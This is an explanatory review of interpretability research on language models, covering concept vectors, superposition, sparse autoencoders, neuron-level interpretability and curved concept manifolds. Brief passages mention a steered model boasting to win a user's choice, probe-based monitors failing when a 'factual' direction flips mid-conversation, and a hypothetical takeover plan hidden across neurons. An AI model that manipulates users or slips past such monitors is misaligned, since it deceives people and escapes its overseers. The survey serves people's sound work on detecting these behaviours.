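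The vectors identified the right parent in 53% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and subject. Mistakes could occur at any level. For example, one model's activations correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. The information took up 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. The subspaces differed between subjects, but the hierarchies inside them had similar shapes.

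Changing the parent was harder than reading it. To change it, the researchers subtracted the old parent's vector and added the new parent's, and counted a success if the new parent became more likely than the old one. They could change Silvassa's parent from India to Japan, but not LeBron James's from basketball player to tennis player. In Qwen3 14B, they could read the parent by projection for 80% of organisms but change it for only 12%.

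Steering vectors can also affect concepts other than the intended one. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used middle-layer activations of Llama models to build 32 axes from pairs of antonyms, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The axes were far from perpendicular. In the smaller model, three dimensions held over 45% of their variation, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular axes. When they steered a word along one axis, the model's ratings of it on other axes shifted in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the axes. For example, steering "piano" toward beautiful tended to make the model rate it as softer.

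In a survey of 1,750 Americans, ratings on the same scales were correlated in ways similar to the overlaps between the vectors, so the model may have learned an association that people have. One could still call the overlaps a flaw in the vectors, since a thing can be both beautiful and hard.

### Why training might produce directions

Word statistics explain some linear structure, but they don't say how it develops during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved this exactly for a very simple network with two layers and no nonlinear function. Its inputs have two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Write s = +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c = +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation for each combination is

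h = m + s·S + c·C + s·c·I

where m, S, C and I are vectors. S and C are the separate effects of shape and colour, and I is their interaction, the part of shape's effect that depends on colour.

Going from circle to square adds 2(S + I) among red things and 2(S − I) among blue things. If I is zero, these are the same vector and shape has one direction. Otherwise, with S and I at right angles, the cosine between the two steps is

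α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|².

If S is twice as long as I, then ν is ¼ and α is 0.6. As α falls, a probe that learns shape from red examples will make more mistakes on blue examples.

The inputs have a ratio of this kind, νₓ, and so do the outputs the network has to produce, νᵧ. Yang and colleagues proved that training ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

If the network must report shape and colour as two separate labels, νᵧ is zero and α reaches 1, however tangled the inputs are. α also reaches 1 if the inputs are untangled, whatever the labels are. If both ratios are ¼, α is 0.6 at the end of training. So a concept gets a single direction when it is independent of the others in either the data or the task.

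Predicting the next word is a much messier task than naming shapes and colours, so directions in language models are probably imperfect. Even in a convolutional network trained on pictures of simple objects, α rose and fell during training and settled well below 1. The exact solution assumes that the final layer is always optimal for the current activations, and that the data are symmetric between the two shapes and the two colours. In extensions of the theory, deeper networks gave better-aligned directions and nonlinear functions weakened them. As the theory implies, removing nonlinearities made linear probes generalise better in Gemma 4 and in DINOv3, a vision model.

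### Concept vectors from averages

The simplest way to get a concept vector is to subtract one average from another. A researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite, runs the model on both, and computes

v = (average activation on the concept texts) − (average activation on the opposite texts).

If the two sets match in every other respect, everything they share cancels out. Collecting matched texts by hand is slow, so for years researchers could study only a few concepts at a time.

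In October 2026, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues found directions for 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety in *From Stories to Features*. Following Sofroniew and colleagues' April 2026 work at Anthropic on emotion vectors, they used a language model to write the texts. Given one sentence describing a contrast, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward system, the model wrote an opening and then two continuations, one for each side of the contrast. The full set contained about two million stories in five languages and ten genres and cost roughly $500.

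When a direction is computed as the difference between two concepts, its description has to name both, because this method gives no vector for one concept alone. "Courage" minus "cowardice" and "courage" minus "recklessness" are different vectors, and neither is more correct as *the* courage direction. A program variable named `courage` would be just as ambiguous, but a reader could look up its definition.

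Separating stories takes much less data than finding a stable direction. Vectors built from eight stories on each side ranked an unseen concept story above an unseen opposite one in 81% to 93% of comparisons for the median concept, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, each built from eight different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and vectors from the two halves of the full set of 1,000 were almost identical. So a probe's high accuracy is poor evidence that its direction is the right one to steer with.

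Scherbakov and colleagues also searched real conversations and web pages for text that matched each vector. In each of three model families, another language model confirmed at least one good example for every concept and at least 64 for about 90% of concepts. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the search kept the 128 best candidates for each side of a contrast out of 128,000 texts. The results show that the vectors can be used to find examples of their concepts in natural text, but not how often they would match text that lacks the concept.

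A language model judged whether each steered answer expressed the concept, stayed relevant and read fluently. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, the best settings averaged between 1.18 and 1.27. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to persuade a user to choose it over similar systems. It offered to discuss its limitations when steered one way and called itself "the ultimate genius" when steered the other way.

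These experiments use the same vector to read a concept, by taking its cosine with the activation, and to change it, by adding the vector to the activation. The two-dimensional example shows that this is not guaranteed to work. A difference of averages is well suited to addition because it doesn't require choosing an inner product, which the cosine does. Yao and colleagues found the same double use in well-known work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added a difference-of-means vector to activations and, separately, removed its direction from them. Both interventions worked, but addition depends on the vector's length, whereas removal depends instead on which directions count as perpendicular, so the two results are not quite evidence about the same object.

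### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A variable in a program normally means the same thing on every line where it is in scope. Researchers derive concept vectors from short, simple texts, then apply them to long conversations, assuming that the vectors still represent the same concepts.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's scores flipped, so false answers now scored as factual. An "ethics" direction flipped in the same way.

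Perhaps that probe had only learned which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers therefore trained a new one on both normal and opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that works for both. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. Basic science questions stayed on the correct side throughout, but questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) switched sides. The effect was similar whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or was processing one that another model had written. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect.

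The direction may have changed its meaning partway through the conversation. But the science questions held steady on the same direction at the same time, so its meaning may instead have been constant and the label "factual" wrong. Along a direction for "true within the current role", answers about vacuums would stay where they were and answers about qualia would flip. Lampinen and colleagues say their results fit the idea that the model is playing a part that the conversation suggests. They also found that steering along such a direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation, though a direction for "true within the current role" might do that too. Under either explanation, a monitor that relied on the label "factual" would fail in the conversations where it was most needed.

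Representations can also shift in ways that help. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the model QwQ-32B puzzles about stacking blocks in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, so that "attack" might mean "pick up". The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the disguised ones, often after reasoning for more than 15,000 tokens. Over the first 7,000 tokens or so, its activations for "attack" grew more like those for whatever word meant "pick up" in other disguised versions, and more like those for "pick up" in the ordinary version. The concept had a fairly consistent direction across versions, and the activations for "attack" moved toward it.

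To test whether the model used these new representations, the researchers took them from late in its reasoning and injected them near the start of other attempts. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, and representations averaged across many disguises worked best. The model that QwQ-32B was built from, which has no special training in reasoning, adapted in nearly the same way when it processed the same text. A concept vector for "attack" taken from ordinary prose would have missed these representations, because the word no longer had its usual meaning in these puzzles.

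## How many concepts share the same neurons

The simplest direction a network could use for a concept is a single neuron. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a network neuron by neuron, much as a programmer reads a list of variables. They tried this early on but kept finding neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The most famous is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Chris Olah and colleagues presented it as a clear case of polysemanticity in 2020. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean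 text. Such neurons are harder to interpret than a badly named variable, which still holds one thing, because a high value in a neuron like 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. On this view, neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and cars because the vectors for both concepts have a large entry at that neuron. The overlap would cause little interference because the network rarely needs to represent cats and cars at the same time.

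The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, although people often treat them as the same thing. If a layer has two neurons and stores two concepts along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a rotation separates the concepts perfectly and there is no superposition. Storing a third concept would require superposition, because two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other.

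### Three concepts in two dimensions

Three concepts, A, B and C, can be represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5.

If only A is present, in the amount 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct amounts. This works because the interference is negative.

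| Concepts present | Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and B are present in equal amounts, each lowers the other's reading to half its true value. If all three concepts are present in equal amounts, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present. Unequal amounts can make a concept disappear from the readings. For example, if the amount of A is 1 and the amount of B is 0.4, the reading for B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes zero.

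The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A network that stored only A and B, at right angles, would never confuse them but would miss C in 1 input out of 100. If each concept were present half the time, half of all inputs would have two or more, and the three-way arrangement would be useless. Superposition therefore suits rare concepts, and most concepts are rare in text.

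### How many concepts fit

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions a network needs to store m concepts when at most k of them are present at once.

Suppose every concept vector has length 1 and no concept is present in an amount above 1. A probe for "France" takes the dot product of the activation with the France vector. It gets the true amount of France plus an error from each other concept present, equal to that concept's amount times its overlap with the France vector. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the errors cannot add up to more than ε. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the worst pair among m of them by a little more, roughly 2√(log m / d). Requiring this to be below ε/k means that

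d ≈ 4k² log m / ε²

dimensions are enough.

With these constants, about 3,500 dimensions can hold a million concepts if no more than four are present at once and errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable. That would fit in the 4,096 dimensions of Gaperon's residual stream. Holding a trillion concepts would take only twice as many dimensions, while allowing eight of the million to be present at once would take four times as many.

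Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement does much better. Any scheme that reads concepts with dot products needs at least about (k² / log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, and adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the probe, as a neuron does, barely reduces this number. Older results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the concepts can be read with any algorithm. But that algorithm has to search for a small set of concepts that adds up to the activation, which a single neuron can't do.

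These bounds cover the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with √k instead of k, and a network that tolerates occasional mistakes could store more concepts. The result proves that a network can store a huge number of concepts, but not that training produces networks that do.

The proof also bears on the difference between reading and steering. The France vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the probe vectors of other concepts, but it doesn't have to be nearly perpendicular to their concept vectors. Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which all the concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, each is almost perpendicular to its own probe vector, and every reading is still accurate. This requires very long vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, each concept vector has to be nearly the same as its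 probe vector.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores concepts in superposition, reading its neurons one at a time won't reveal them. Researchers have usually responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

An SAE first computes an amount for each item on the list, using one dot product per item and replacing negative results with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

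ĥ = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with amounts x and directions v, except that the training procedure chooses the directions. In the standard version, it does so by minimising

|h − ĥ|² + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large x's, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the v's longer and the x's smaller.

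Neuronpedia lists 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so there are 32 feature directions for every dimension. One of these features raises the score of the token "liness" more than that of any other token, followed by a token for "clean". Its direction is spread widely over the stream, and its largest coordinate accounts for only 0.5% of the total.

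The SAE numbers its features but doesn't name them. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model the texts in which the feature was most active and the tokens whose scores it raises, and ask it what they have in common. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, labeled one feature in Llama 3.3 70B "clean and prepared processing". A label like that is hard to use because it isn't clear what text would show it to be wrong.

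SAEs caused a lot of excitement in 2023 and 2024. Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Within a year, Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. The features often looked very interpretable when researchers inspected the texts that activated them most.

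### Problems with the lists

If the concepts an SAE finds are really in the network, another SAE trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. The other features might still correspond to something in the network, but one SAE's features can't be a complete list of the concepts there.

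The features found also depend on the size of the list, which a researcher has to choose. A short list might have one feature for France, while a longer one has separate features for French wine, French politics and French grammar. Researchers call this feature splitting. People also use both broad and narrow concepts, so it isn't obviously a fault, but it means researchers can't work out the number of concepts by counting features.

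Feature absorption is a worse problem, and it results from the penalty on amounts. Suppose a network represents "country" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the country is France. A text about France then has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds this with two amounts of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single France feature along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it just as well with one amount of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the single France feature because its penalty is lower. The "country" feature then responds to Japan and Brazil but not to France, and someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would have no reason to suspect that France was missing.

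Labels can also be too narrow. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how a feature that researchers labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to seemingly unrelated text. SAEs are also subject to the dead-salmon problem. SAEs trained on transformers with random parameters can get interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers, perhaps because the text itself has a structure that a random network largely preserves.

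Practical tests did the most to change researchers' minds. AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, difference-of-means vectors scored about 0.94 at detecting concepts, and SAE features scored about 0.70. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 out of 2, and SAE features scored under 0.2. Difference-of-means vectors were only a little better than SAEs at steering, so the steering results mostly show how well prompting works. The concepts in the test came from the labels of SAE features, which should have given SAEs an advantage. Bad labels, rather than bad directions, may explain part of the SAEs' low scores, but users need accurate labels as well as good directions.

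Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. It tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes restricted to a few SAE features, particularly on the unfamiliar prompts. The team moved most of its effort away from SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours later that year that probes were simple and boring but worked. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, but thought that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would still be a real help.

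These comparisons may be unfair to SAEs in one respect. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher has to know in advance which concept to look for, while an SAE might find a concept that nobody had thought of. This is a reason to use SAEs to suggest hypotheses and then test them some other way.

### The argument that networks are already clean

SAEs were developed to separate concepts that share neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had never mixed concepts in the first place. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view in 2020 as one of Olah's co-authors. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

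Cammarata looked again at the grid of cats and cars for neuron 4e:55, asked what single thing the pictures might share, and saw that both contain a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it ignores the face of a dobermann and the shell of a snail. These extra cases matter because a clever enough person can find something in common between any two things, but the V-shape explanation also gives a reason to expect the response to a pool table, which "cats and cars" does not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which clarified that the neuron does still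 detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape across several kinds of object. Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car signal there for later use, some later neuron would have to respond to that combination, and Cammarata says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

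In the original InceptionV1, people could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different cars. This counts against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by combining unrelated concepts, since the small versions should then have been the most mixed.

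This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because a prediction based on superposition failed. However, it comes from one family of image models and relies on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

Some neurons may look mixed for reasons other than superposition. Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from one thing to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons look mixed only because of the tools used to study them. A neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When the strings were decoded and the Bengali was translated, both were also about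 "pr". A neuron for the *Titanic* had some apparently unrelated uses, but in those cases the next word was "boat", which a tool that looked only at preceding text had missed.

The most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can take large positive values, which add its output vector to the residual stream, or large negative values, which subtract it. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs, or "poles", of each neuron separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

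He cautions that the percentages depend on the layer, on how weak an activation one includes, and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages should be counted together. Weak activations tend to include more distantly related things. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he counted only strong activations, in the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he would have preferred not to give a single score, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

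Cammarata concludes that networks group similar things together and do little else, so researchers can study their neurons directly. He says this goes better with current tools than most people expect, and that the work speeds up because each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand. He also suggests, while marking the idea as highly speculative, that studying neurons directly may be most of what interpretability needs. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in a review of the essay and its reception.

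### Follow-up experiments

A more technical study that Goodfire published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for any one token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these MLPs to zero raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by just 2.9%. The neurons therefore affect the model's predictions mostly when they are strongly active, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

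The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They say some are genuinely polysemantic.

The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions by using them to make predictions. Given a description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles text that activates the neuron. Text that nearly fits the description would be harder to tell apart. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could undo. In another demanding test, the agents could write new passages that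 activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still have a single, consistent effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of only at its inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a prompt about password-cracking software and to a prompt about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the software's name, John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

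*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on the kind of practical task that SAEs had done badly on. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. These results are good given that neurons need no training or labelled examples, but a probe is still the better choice for detection when labelled data is available.

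### What the percentages measure

Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Cammarata's 90% measures something different from the 1.7% figure from 2023 that news reports often set beside it. The 1.7% comes from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations. The 90% is the share of poles in a different and much newer model that have one main job, judging mainly by their stronger activations. A neuron can have one main job even if no short explanation accounts for half of the variation in its activations.

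A fairer comparison uses the same network. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the entire rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the essay's own examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture.

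The disagreement is partly about what counts as one job. Cammarata sees "iy" and "do it yourself" as a single job with offshoots, because the network got from one to the other by small steps. But anyone interpreting a given activation of the neuron still has to decide which of the two it means, and for that purpose the neuron is as ambiguous as it would be under superposition.

The choice of texts also matters, because a description based on ordinary text could be accurate for such text but fail on the inputs that safety researchers care about most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the descriptions tested on gibberish, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

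*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) independently examined the result on weak activations by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So a complete account of how a large model processes one token might have to mention hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear description. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the always-on MLP in each layer of the Qwen model they studied. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure directly.

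### Readable neurons and missing concepts

Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't follow that researchers can find any given concept. Nanda told the Hindustan Times that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so checking the combinations one by one is impractical. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

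Many concepts may also lack a neuron of their own, even if every neuron represents a concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a researcher can make sense of them, but no single one holds the fact. Cammarata expects something similar for deception, which he calls a useful first frame for what is probably a collection of smaller mechanisms. If he is right, a search for a single deception neuron would fail even in a network where every neuron can be interpreted, and a researcher would have to work out which neurons together amount to deception.

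Superposition can occur in the residual stream even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a stream that is 1,600 numbers wide. Each neuron adds its own direction, and no more than 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. The neurons' outputs therefore overlap, which causes the same interference for the layers that read the stream as in the example with three concepts and two dimensions.

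## Concepts as curves and surfaces

A single direction is a poor fit for the days of the week. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the two are as far apart as possible, although one follows the other. A circle avoids this. Put Monday at (1, 0) and place each later day another seventh of a turn around:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
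| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

"Three days later" is now a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, which sends (x, y) to (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y). It takes Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday. Adding a fixed vector can't do both. The vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43), and adding it to Friday gives (−2.80, 0), which is nearly three times as far from the centre as any day.

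The straight line from Monday to Thursday also leaves the circle. Its midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where no day is much nearer than the others. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A programmer would represent "is French" as a yes/no value, a temperature as a number, and a day of the week as a number that wraps around, as in `(day + 3) % 7`. In a network's activation space, a yes/no concept needs only two points along a direction, a number needs a continuous range along a direction, and a cyclic number needs at least a plane. Researchers call a curve or surface in this space a *manifold* when a concept's value varies smoothly along it. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because one number, the angle, specifies a point on it, but the circle spans two dimensions.

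### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE features with similar directions. They counted a two-dimensional feature as a single unit only if no rotation could split it into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might be. A circle passes this test because its coordinates constrain each other, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y.

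They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation. Having the circle was not enough to do the task, since GPT-2 has one too and answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

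It would be natural to guess that a model with a circle of months answers "six months after August" by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does something closer to this:

```
total = month_number["August"] + 6
answer = month_name[total % 12]
```

The model first computes 8 + 6 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. When the model got a month wrong, it had often still done the addition correctly. Given "twenty months after October", for example, it could reach 30 internally but fail to convert it to a month.

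A group of 28 neurons in one layer does most of the adding, for months, days, hours and plain numbers alike. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons use circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal digits, rather than every 12. The model does have a circle of months and can read the month from it, but the calculation happens elsewhere. The shape of a representation is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm that uses it.

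### A curve for counting characters

An earlier Anthropic study provides better evidence of rotation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are on the current line, compare that count with the width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

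A linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect), but the count does not have a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to hold 95% of its variation. A linear probe can do well on such a curve, just as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

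One use of the extra dimensions is to make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. If 150 counts sat at equal steps along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish or the largest would need a very large activation. A curve that winds through several dimensions keeps neighbours apart with smaller activations.

The extra dimensions also let an attention head compare the character count with the line width. If each were a single number and the head multiplied them, a line with 40 of 45 characters used would score 40 × 45 = 1,800, while one with 45 of 80 used would score 3,600 despite having much more room left. With curves, the head can rotate the count's curve until each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The dot product is then large when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with different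 offsets and together give a precise estimate of the space left.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers took a prompt whose current line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts. Changing the activation in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

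The same curve can also be described as a list of ten features that together cover it in overlapping ranges. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, for example, and another to about 45 to 65. The researchers regard the two descriptions as equivalent here. The curve is simpler, but drawing it requires knowing in advance which quantity to look for, and the researchers found the features first.

### Steering along a curve

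Characters and calendars are fairly special cases. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for manifolds across a wider range of concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). They filled templates such as "They are … years old" with many values and plotted the activations. Ages and temperatures lay along lines, days around a circle, and years along a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue and lightness varying across it.

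They then steered the model by moving an activation in small steps between the average activations for neighbouring values. When the prompt was a sentence giving the temperature followed by "which is", the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly as the activation moved.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this kind of steering with steering along a straight line. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. They also measured how much the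 outputs differed from those the model produces without intervention. The total difference for days was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49.

Both routes begin and end at the same activations, so following the curve has no advantage when the only goal is to change Monday to Thursday. The curve helps with intermediate values, if the concept has any.

The circle that represents the days of the week may have no meaningful points between the days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that a smooth curve can be drawn through any set of points, whether or not the gaps mean anything. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, where a change in the activation turns almost directly into a change in the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly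 between days, so the later layers processed the circle more like seven separate states than a continuous curve.

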